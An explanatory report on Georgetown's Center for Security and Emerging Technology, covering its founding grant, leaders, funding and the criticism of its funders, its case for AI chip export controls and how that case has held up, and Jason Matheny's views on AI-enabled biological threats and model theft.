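# The Leaders of Georgetown's CSET and Their Views on AI

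## How CSET was founded, funded and led

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and they write mainly for government policymakers and their advisers. Georgetown launched the center in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco. Jason Matheny led the center until March 2021, Dewey Murdick led it until September 2025, and Helen Toner has led it since then.

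CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists seven research teams, which cover military applications of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce, Chinese technology programs, and data. In 2025 the applications team reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to learn how Chinese companies and the People's Liberation Army work together on military AI. The data team maintains free public tools, including a map of the world's scientific research and a guide to the semiconductor supply chain. Toner writes in the same report that CSET quickly became the world's largest research organization working on AI policy, though this is the center's own estimate.

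Three terms recur in this work. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. An export control is a legal rule that bans selling certain goods or technology abroad or requires a license to do so. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The case for the 2019 grant

Open Philanthropy explained its decision to fund CSET in a public write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication. It argued that if AI research kept moving quickly, governments would face more frequent demands to act, and a large funding decision or a new regulation could greatly change the technology's benefits and risks. Nobody in 2019 could foresee which details of those decisions would matter, so funding good advice to policymakers over the long run looked like a better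 use of money than funding a campaign for any one policy.

Open Philanthropy also thought that people in national security and foreign policy tended to mistake technological superiority for security. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. A country can have a large lead in a technology and still suffer a disastrous accident with it. A lead also doesn't prevent what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than from any single component. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology.

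Open Philanthropy counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks of advanced AI. Its examples of emergent effects were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. In its view, a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both kinds of risk much worse, and officials who took both seriously could reduce the danger. Open Philanthropy was already committed to this diagnosis, since it had paid for outreach about Danzig's report.

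CSET has also looked beyond that concern. In April 2025 it held its first spring symposium, titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", which is close to the preoccupation Open Philanthropy had hoped to temper. A country might want both a lead and fewer accidents, but the two aims favor different research priorities.

In its write-up, Open Philanthropy acknowledged several risks. The grant might have come too early, because useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give and Open Philanthropy considered the benefits and risks of advanced AI speculative and poorly understood. It also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might cause this simply by drawing attention to the subject. Any new organization would also meet unforeseen obstacles. Finally, the case for the grant depended substantially on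 Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and its "alignment with" the center's future plans.

It went ahead with the grant under what it calls a "hits-based" approach, which accepts that many grants will fail if a few succeed on a large scale. The grant was large compared with its others, partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

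### Jason Matheny, 2019 to 2021

Matheny came to security from public health. RAND's profile *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) traces the change to when Matheny was working on HIV prevention in India and learned that scientists had synthesized the polio virus in a test tube. That meant someone might one day rebuild smallpox. Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had urged caution about biotechnology early on. Marshall invited Matheny to meet in Washington.

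A few years later Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, to work on detecting biological weapons. He then directed its Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events. He ran the agency from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). CSET says he also co-led, while at IARPA, the national AI research and development plan that the White House released in 2016.

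Open Philanthropy had checked this reputation in conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, whom it did not name because they spoke on background. It was also confident because it believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, and it cited his years in global health as evidence.

The founding team included intelligence officers, academics and lawyers. William Hannas had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and wrote on cybersecurity and statecraft. Both of Matheny's successors were also on the team, Murdick as director of data science and Toner as director of strategy and plans.

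Matheny stayed a little over two years. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced that he was joining the Biden White House, where he held three titles at once: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission had issued its recommendations days before the announcement, and FedScoop pointed out that Matheny would now help oversee the policies the commission wanted to change.

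RAND, the policy research institution in Santa Monica, announced on June 7, 2022 that Matheny would become its sixth president and chief executive on July 5 (RAND, 2022). He still held the post in May 2026 (RAND, 2026).

### Dewey Murdick, 2021 to 2025

Murdick became interim director in March 2021 and later director. He too had worked at IARPA, where he managed programs and co-founded an office for anticipatory intelligence. He was then chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and later director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. He specialized in using large datasets to track science and technology.

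Open Philanthropy had named Matheny's departure as a reason to reconsider its support for CSET. In August 2021, five months after he left, it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, which suggests that its support no longer depended on the center's founder.

When CSET announced the new funding, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. This growth took place under both Matheny and Murdick. Former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and some current staff were serving as fellows in the legislative and executive branches.

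During Murdick's tenure CSET also funded technical research through a program called Foundational Research Grants, which it describes as a multimillion-dollar operation. By 2024 Toner, previously director of strategy, was director of strategy and Foundational Research Grants. Among other projects, CSET funded a study by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory on how to measure the reliability of machine learning systems and whether such measures predict how the systems perform in the real world.

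Murdick led CSET from March 2021 to September 2, 2025, which is closer to four and a half years than the "nearly five years" CSET credited him with when he stepped down. He stayed at Georgetown as a senior fellow in the university's new Academic Innovation Network, where he leads research on how students and professors can work with AI. Georgetown University's *Redefining Learning for the AI Age* also lists him as a professor of the practice. In Georgetown University's *A Q&A with Dewey Murdick, Leader of Georgetown’s New AI Learning Incubator*, he described CSET's method as "we don't pick sides".

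### Helen Toner, from 2025

Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025 and permanent executive director in June 2026. Unlike her predecessors, she did not come from government. She studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne, then earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. As a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, and joined CSET when it was founded. While at CSET, she also served on OpenAI's board.

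On taking the job Toner told CSET that its mission would not change. She did use the change of leadership for a strategic review, together with Cara LaPointe, who arrived as director of analysis in the fall of 2025. It produced four priorities for 2026:

- more analysis of the American and Chinese technology ecosystems
- continued work on how the United States can responsibly adopt AI for national security missions
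- investment in Project ATLAS, which uses language models to pull usable information out of large and messy collections of scientific research
- a wider focus on the security and governance implications of frontier AI.

The first two continue what CSET already did, and ATLAS builds on the data team's existing map of science. The fourth is the clearest shift. Toner explained that analysts once had to choose between concrete work on fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones, but by 2025 they could often do grounded research on advanced systems that already existed or that someone could soon build. CSET had moved in this direction shortly before she became its head, when it held a closed-door workshop in the summer of 2025 on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems.

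In October 2025 the center also gained an advisory board with six founding members. Alan Estevez is a former under secretary of commerce who ran the bureau in charge of export controls. Michael Brown, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is now a partner at the investment firm Shield Capital, and Sarah Sewall, a former State Department official, is at the investor IQT. Lauren Bedula works at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, and Michael Howard is chief operating officer of Maryland's public pension system. Joel Meyer is in charge of business with civilian federal agencies at Anthropic, which builds frontier AI.

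### Adding up the money

Open Philanthropy's three listed grants to CSET total $101.92 million. The first provided $55 million over five years to found the center. In January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge, Open Philanthropy added $8 million, particularly for work on AI and security. The third grant, in August 2021, was for $38.92 million.

CSET's own figures differ slightly. It announced an increase of $42 million, $3.08 million more than the August grant, which would bring total funds to "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025. The announcement gives no breakdown. If the $42 million came on top of both earlier grants, the total would be $105 million. If it replaced the January 2021 grant in the count, the total would be $97 million, the figure in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). With a total of $97 million,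 CSET could pass $100 million only by including other funders, and it did thank two, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. The safest figure for what Open Philanthropy gave in these years is the sum of the listed grants, just under $102 million, or about $14.6 million a year over seven years.

For 2025 CSET published its donors in bands:

| Size of gift in 2025 | Donors |
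|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Craig Falls; Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | William and Flora Hewlett Foundation; Smith Richardson Foundation; NobleReach Foundation; Eric Schmidt |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple; Forterra; Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation; Joel Farquhar; NVIDIA; Richard Danzig |

Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm, and Schmidt is a former Google chief executive. NVIDIA designs the AI chips at the center of the dispute over exports to China. Danzig is the former Navy secretary whose report shaped the case for founding CSET.

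Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is not on the list under either name. It may still fund the center, because the list covers only gifts made during 2025 and CSET could be spending an earlier grant. The bands also don't show how far CSET has replaced its founding money, because the top band has no upper limit. Gifts for the year totaled at least about $2.45 million, roughly a sixth of Open Philanthropy's earlier annual average.

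### The criticism of funder influence

For most of CSET's history, one funder supplied nearly all of its money, and that funder has drawn criticism for its influence in Washington. CSET describes its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives".

The best-known version came from Politico in October 2023. Lazzaro (2023) summarized it for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network would steer Congress toward the long-term risks of AI and away from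 more immediate rules that would bind technology companies. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to cover the salaries of people on loan to the government.

Lazzaro does not name CSET, and the complaint is about fellows in government offices, not what a research center publishes. A Washington Examiner article from April 2026 is more closely connected to CSET. It used government records to show that Matheny, once in the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under the same law to help shape AI policy, including the limits on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz had argued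 more generally, in letters to federal agencies in 2024, that such fellows might be serving their organizations' funders and not the public.

Some of the evidence weakens the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the records do not show a donor paying for that work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. A stake in Anthropic cannot explain why CSET exists, because the founding grant came two years before that investment. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET do not prove that the center or its donors dictated their views, and noted that donors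 often support people who already agree with them.

CSET's answer rests on how it sets its agenda. When announcing the enlarged grant, Murdick said that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables, and that experts shaped the agenda. Toner adds that CSET has no house view, so its researchers can disagree even on the most contested issues. The later grants support this account. Open Philanthropy gave both as general support, which gives a funder less control over any single report than commissioning reports individually.

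That is a reasonable defense of CSET's findings, but it applies less to the choice of subject and people. A funder that makes those choices well at the start has little need to give instructions later. Open Philanthropy decided that Washington needed a center on AI and security, backed a founder partly because he shared its outlook, and reserved the right to reconsider if he left. Toner had been on Open Philanthropy's staff. CSET also stated publicly from the beginning that one of its goals was to prepare people for key roles in the policy community, so its staff's moves into government were part of the plan.

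A different problem is that companies with a direct commercial interest in AI policy now appear on the 2025 donor list. NVIDIA gave less than $15,000, too little to matter much to a center of this size. But Google.org gave $1 million or more, which is enough to matter, and Google develops frontier AI, the subject on which Toner has chosen to expand CSET's work.

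## Controlling AI chips: CSET's argument and how it has fared

From its first year, CSET argued that the United States and its allies should use export controls to keep China dependent on them for AI chips. An AI chip is a processor specialized for the calculations of AI, and it does them far more efficiently than a general-purpose processor. Saif Khan, then a research fellow at CSET, made most of the case in papers published between 2019 and 2021. He concentrated on hardware because export controls work poorly on general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms. The argument needs five claims to hold:

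- Advanced AI needs very large amounts of compute.
- Only leading-edge AI chips supply that compute at an affordable price.
- A few firms in the United States and allied countries control the production of those chips.
- China cannot soon replace those firms.
- Denying China the technology brings more security than it costs.

### How much AI depends on compute

Khan (2020) pointed out in *Why AI Chips Matter* that the compute behind leading AI systems had doubled every few months since 2012. Training one of the best systems from Google's DeepMind cost between $5 million and $100 million, and compute made up nearly 30 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

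Two of Khan's colleagues doubted that this could last. OpenAI's researchers had found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, and *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimated what that growth would cost at Google's cloud rates. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost about $1.65 million to train, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. After about 16 more doublings, in June 2026, training one model would cost as much as U.S. GDP. Even if chips got cheaper and a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the date would slip only to May 2027.

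Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms. They advised the government to invest in talented researchers, not just outspend rivals on compute. This complicates the case for chip controls, because a country with good researchers could make up for some of the hardware it lacks.

They were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not continue. It would have led to a model that cost as much as a year of US economic output, and nobody has spent that much. But compute is still central to AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls chips the most important physical input to training and running AI systems.

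### The cost of using worse chips

A country without the best AI chips could use older ones or general-purpose processors. Khan and Mann estimated the penalty for each in *AI Chips*, a technical report of April 2020. They estimated that, over a three-year working life, chips made with transistors of 16 nanometers or smaller are at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with older technology. Designs specialized for AI are a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as general-purpose designs. Khan's shorter paper multiplied the two estimates to get a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

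At the upper figure for chip design, an AI chip is a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor. According to CSET's summary of the technical report, that advantage equals 26 years of ordinary improvement in such processors. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, so this assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.6 years.

The calculation relies partly on estimates of what a chip factory charges. A TechSpot article, *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, reproduced the estimates for 2020. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts them. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

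| Manufacturing process | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Implied chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nanometers | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nanometers | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nanometers | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nanometers | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

A wafer made with a newer process costs much more but holds many more chips, so the price per chip changes little. All four processes are state of the art by Khan's definition, and the oldest costs only about 40 percent more per chip than the newest. Electricity accounts for more of the extra cost of older technology than chip prices do, because bigger transistors use more power and the electricity bills soon exceed the price of the chip.

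Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, criticized these estimates in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020). He objected that CSET had applied one depreciation rate of about 25 percent to every process, while TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten. He judged CSET's prices too low for the old 90-nanometer process and too high for 5 nanometers, though not by a factor of ten. Correcting both errors would make old chips more expensive and new ones cheaper, which would strengthen Khan and Mann's conclusion.

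A more serious difficulty is that losing access to American AI chips would not subject China to the combined penalty of up to 10,000 times. The essay *Compute Governance*, published on the Alignment Forum, questions the assumption behind such proposals that advanced AI research requires leading-edge, specialized hardware. China can design its own AI chips, so it would not have to go back to general-purpose processors. It would face only the penalty for older manufacturing, which Khan put at 10 times or more.

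Matheny has asked how many times the normal cost a determined state would pay for worse chips. At ten times the cost, a $100 million training run would cost $1 billion. Lohn and Musser noted that the search for the Higgs boson cost about $13 billion, so a government could afford a few such runs. Serving millions of users every day at ten times the cost would be much harder. Money also doesn't guarantee access to chips. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek: "Money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was the ban on chip shipments.

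### Who controls the supply

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform, which lets them deny it to others. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified the main chokepoint as photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced photolithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and cost more than $100 million each in 2019. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold the next best type, immersion machines, which factories use for chips between 45 and 7 nanometers.

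Other steps in chip production are also concentrated. Three countries had more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and the factories able to make state-of-the-art AI chips had 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that a single company in Taiwan still made almost all of the specialized chips used for frontier AI.

Khan's plan needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation because the United States does not control the most important chokepoint. But American firms have strong positions in the machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material on a chip. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, described how much pressure this lets the United States apply. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut off Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that it accused of stealing trade secrets and that had just built a $6 billion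 plant. Staff from the American supplier Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

Khan thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years, because it lacked workers with the know-how, the machines were extremely complex, and the established firms had great advantages. If the three countries withheld their equipment, he expected Chinese factories to eventually fall back to 90 nanometers at best. But he conceded that nobody knew how long China would need to acquire the know-how if it made a concerted effort.

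China's spending at the time supported his forecast. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, reported subsidies of about $15 billion a year. Of an initial $12.7 billion, only 8 percent went to equipment and materials, while 65 percent went to factories that depended on imported tools. An export ban gives China a strong reason to shift money toward equipment and materials, so the controls could shorten the delay they are meant to create.

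### Which exports to stop

Khan acknowledged that controls have drawbacks. China provided between 15 and 30 percent of revenue at the six leading equipment companies. Firms might move operations abroad to escape the rules, as some had done after the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate.

In his 2021 paper, he tried to limit these costs by treating chipmaking equipment and finished chips differently. He argued that the allies should refuse to sell China the equipment and materials for advanced chip factories. They should keep selling it finished chips for peaceful commercial use, restricting only sales for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. He also advised against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

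The reasoning is that a seller has leverage over a dependent buyer only while the sales continue. A country that gets no chips has less to lose by defying the seller and more reason to build its own. But the plan requires officials to distinguish military customers from commercial ones, which CSET's own research soon showed to be hard.

### What the Chinese military buys

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had released in 2020. The researchers found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American-designed. Probably none of the chips needed an export license. The military bought through intermediaries, and none of the seven vendors was on an American list of restricted buyers.

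Ninety-seven chips is a small number. GPT-3 alone had needed a system equivalent to one of the world's five largest supercomputers. Public records also leave out secret purchases, so the study is better evidence of how the military bought chips than of how many it had. Because officials could not keep up with changing intermediaries, the study recommended controls based on a chip's technical characteristics and imposed jointly with allies. It also warned that an embargo on the whole country could harm American security and economic interests.

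CSET's 2025 review of Chinese defense contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at suppliers of AI in general. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find relevant notices and extract details, and checked a subset by hand. Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, they studied the 338 that won two or more.

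State-owned companies and research institutions with defense ties still held eleven of the top fifteen places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Most were not under American sanctions. The contracts were usually small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The data exclude classified purchases and rely on what companies disclose about their owners, so some of the apparently private firms almost certainly have hidden ties to the state.

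Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, applied this work to chips in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* described hundreds of military requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled NVIDIA H100 chips. Earlier, a military unit had sought time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to provide NVIDIA chips.

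They also found requests for Chinese language models, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Since Chinese companies had trained many such models on American-designed chips, McFaul and Bresnick argued that slowing those companies would slow the military too. This goes beyond Khan's 2021 position because it treats ordinary commercial sales as a military concern. The requests do not prove that anything was delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick said they could not measure how many American chips the military uses.

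Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, found something similar in more than 3,800 procurement records involving 374 companies. The controls had caused friction and shortages, but China's military had kept acquiring restricted NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA, a small donor to CSET that would gain from sales to China, disputes that this matters. In The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, a spokesperson dismissed the idea that China's military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said the country had more than enough chips of its own. McFaul and Bresnick did find many requests that required domestic technology, but other units still asked for H100s by name.

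### The rules of October 7, 2022

Before 2022, American rules were much looser. In his paper on exports, Khan noted that the control list did not cover graphics processors, the AI chips that developers use most for training, and that officials had approved most license applications for the goods it did cover.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued rules requiring a license to export chips above set performance levels to China. The rules also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for advanced chip factories, and restricted the help Americans could give those factories. Burgiss (2025) notes in *China’s Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* that the rules applied to NVIDIA's A100 and H100. NVIDIA then designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which the department also restricted in October 2023.

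Several people from CSET worked in the government that wrote the rules. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Khan went to work there on the same subject. Buchanan was also in the White House, but Matheny had already left for RAND when the rules came out. Kevin Wolf became a fellow at CSET after running export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama.

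These moves show access and shared expertise, but the evidence of influence is more limited. The Washington Examiner's records connect Buchanan's recruitment to the chip limits, and *Compute Governance* says Khan's research came before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2021. Neither source establishes who decided what the rules would contain.

The rules only partly match CSET's published advice. They restricted chipmaking equipment, as Khan had proposed, and defined chips by technical performance, as *Silicon Twist* had recommended four months earlier. But the United States imposed them before seeking allied support. Japan announced its own equipment controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. The rules also went further than CSET's papers by blocking sales of the best chips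 to commercial buyers, whom Khan had wanted to keep as customers.

In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article written with the Georgetown professor Charles Kupchan, two of CSET's own analysts, Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, argued that the controls would delay China's AI only temporarily. Khan had also expected the advantage to run out eventually. The disagreement is over how long the delay will last and whether it justifies the downsides.

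### How the claims stand in 2026

The policy has loosened since 2022. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet from the Washington research organization C4ADS, describes a license requirement for the highest-performance chips, with licenses for China denied by default. But in December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of NVIDIA's H200. IFP estimates that the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the control threshold. In April 2026 Congress was considering dozens of bills to again tighten the controls, which the White House seemed willing to negotiate with China.

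Smuggling weakens whatever rule is in force. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. The range for smuggling is very wide, but the median estimate is 70 percent of Huawei's maximum output.

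China has already made chips far more advanced than the 90 nanometers in Khan's forecast. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. This does not refute the forecast, because Khan assumed that the allies would withhold immersion machines, and SMIC had been able to buy them for years. He had written that these machines could print chips down to 7 nanometers. Delay also helped China obtain high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. IFP reports that news of planned controls on this memory leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Khan also claimed that China would not build a competitive photolithography industry of its own by the end of 2029. For now, Epoch AI still counts ASML's most advanced machines as a chokepoint.

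The quality of Chinese models is the hardest evidence for supporters of the controls to explain. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The controls have failed if their aim was to keep Chinese models years behind.

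The three-month figure cannot show how close China would have come without them. Chinese companies have used American chips bought legally or through smugglers, and McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that these companies trained models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. The calculation also leaves out unreleased models, and it measures a model's quality, not how many copies a country can run at once, which depends directly on its supply of chips.

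A short lag weakens the case for slowing Chinese companies in order to slow the Chinese military. The military can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released, so delaying the companies by a few months gives the United States only those few months. Chip controls can still limit how widely the military uses such a model, but the procurement records do not show how much compute the military has.

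## How Matheny and Murdick describe the risks of AI

Like supporters of chip controls, Matheny wants to keep powerful AI away from a rival state. But the danger he has described in most detail is that not only a state but also a group or an individual could use synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and viruses, to build new viruses able to kill many millions of people. He gave this warning to the House intelligence committee in February 2023, in a statement that RAND (2023) published. In it, he treated AI as a separate threat and linked it to cyber weapons and disinformation. Eight days later he told a Senate committee that AI could also help design advanced biological weapons.

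### Cheaper attacks and costly defenses

Matheny argues that a lack of know-how has kept most malicious groups from building biological weapons, and that AI makes this know-how easier to get. If attacks also become cheaper while defenses do not, he argues, more people can do harm that society cannot afford to prevent.

Cheaper ways of building viruses would support only part of this argument. To make a weapon, an attacker must also do difficult laboratory work without causing an accident or getting caught. Progress in biotechnology can lower the price of synthesis without any help from a chatbot, so a lower price is little evidence about AI. AI's contribution depends on the claim about know-how, and Matheny was cautious about that claim. He told the magazine WIRED that models probably could not yet tutor a novice.

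Much of the doubt concerns tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which written instructions convey badly. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can do hard laboratory work, but making a virus takes different skills from making an explosive, and one success is not evidence of how many others tried and failed.

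RAND has done more work on the subject under Matheny, though its researchers' conclusions are not statements of his own. In 2025 it released an index rating the risk of AI tools that could enable biological weapons. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. These exercises can expose weaknesses in a government's response, but they assume the virus exists and cannot show how likely such a virus is. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse as a growing concern as AI systems become more capable and easier to obtain.

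Matheny also worries about people who already know how to make biological weapons. In *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), an interview from June 2023, he said the Soviet biological weapons program had built an arsenal that made no strategic sense. He attributed this to laboratories that wanted prestige and managers who wanted promotions and interesting problems that would attract good scientists. He thought people still underestimated the risk of a laboratory accident, a desperate leader with bad advice, or an insider acting out of nationalist fervor. These dangers would remain even if AI never taught a novice anything.

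He also argued that the United States had left its defenses weak. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and caused over $10 trillion in economic damage, although it killed fewer than one percent of those infected. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people in a year, and Matheny was not sure that the country could prevent such a pandemic today. Even after COVID-19, he said, it had not made the investments that would meaningfully reduce the risk. If so, the gap between attack and defense is partly due to underinvestment, and a government could narrow it without doing anything about AI.

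### Why AI is hard for governments

Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, gave the Senate homeland security committee four reasons why AI threats are difficult for governments:

- Commercial companies drive the technology, and they often operate outside national security frameworks.
- The technology usually advances faster than the government can change its policies or reorganize its agencies.
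- The people able to assess it mostly work in the private sector and have rarely worked on national security.
- AI lacks the usual signs that let intelligence agencies tell harmless use from malicious use, or an accident from an attack, and identify who was responsible.

He had given nearly the same list for AI and synthetic biology together the week before. The first three reasons would fit many fast-moving commercial technologies. The fourth is more troublesome because, while a satellite can photograph a missile base, a drug company and a weapons program could use the same model on the same chips.

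Matheny proposed eight actions for the Department of Homeland Security and other security agencies. One was to treat the high-performance hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure, and to consider requirements for tracking where it goes and what people use it for. Hardware is easier to follow than software because someone has to make it, ship it and plug it in. But CSET had found the year before that China's military bought American-designed chips through intermediaries, so a record of the first sale would not show who ended up with them. Tracking what people do with the chips would be more intrusive, since somebody would have to inspect or report customers' work.

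He also proposed that the government give leading private-sector specialists short-term appointments and security clearances to address the shortage of expertise, and that it spend more on biosecurity to strengthen weak biological defenses. He asked the agencies to consider a regulatory framework that weighed AI's effects on security, civil liberties and competitiveness.

### Theft, sabotage and racing

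In April 2023 Matheny told a Senate armed services subcommittee that he feared new cyber and biological weapons for which the country had no reliable defenses. In RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a video summary of the testimony, he says such weapons would most likely be made with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology, chips or chipmaking equipment. He thought the strongest argument for pausing AI development was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity.

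Theft of AI models would undo much of what chip controls achieve. The controls make it harder to train a frontier model, but a thief who copies a trained one needs only enough compute to run it.

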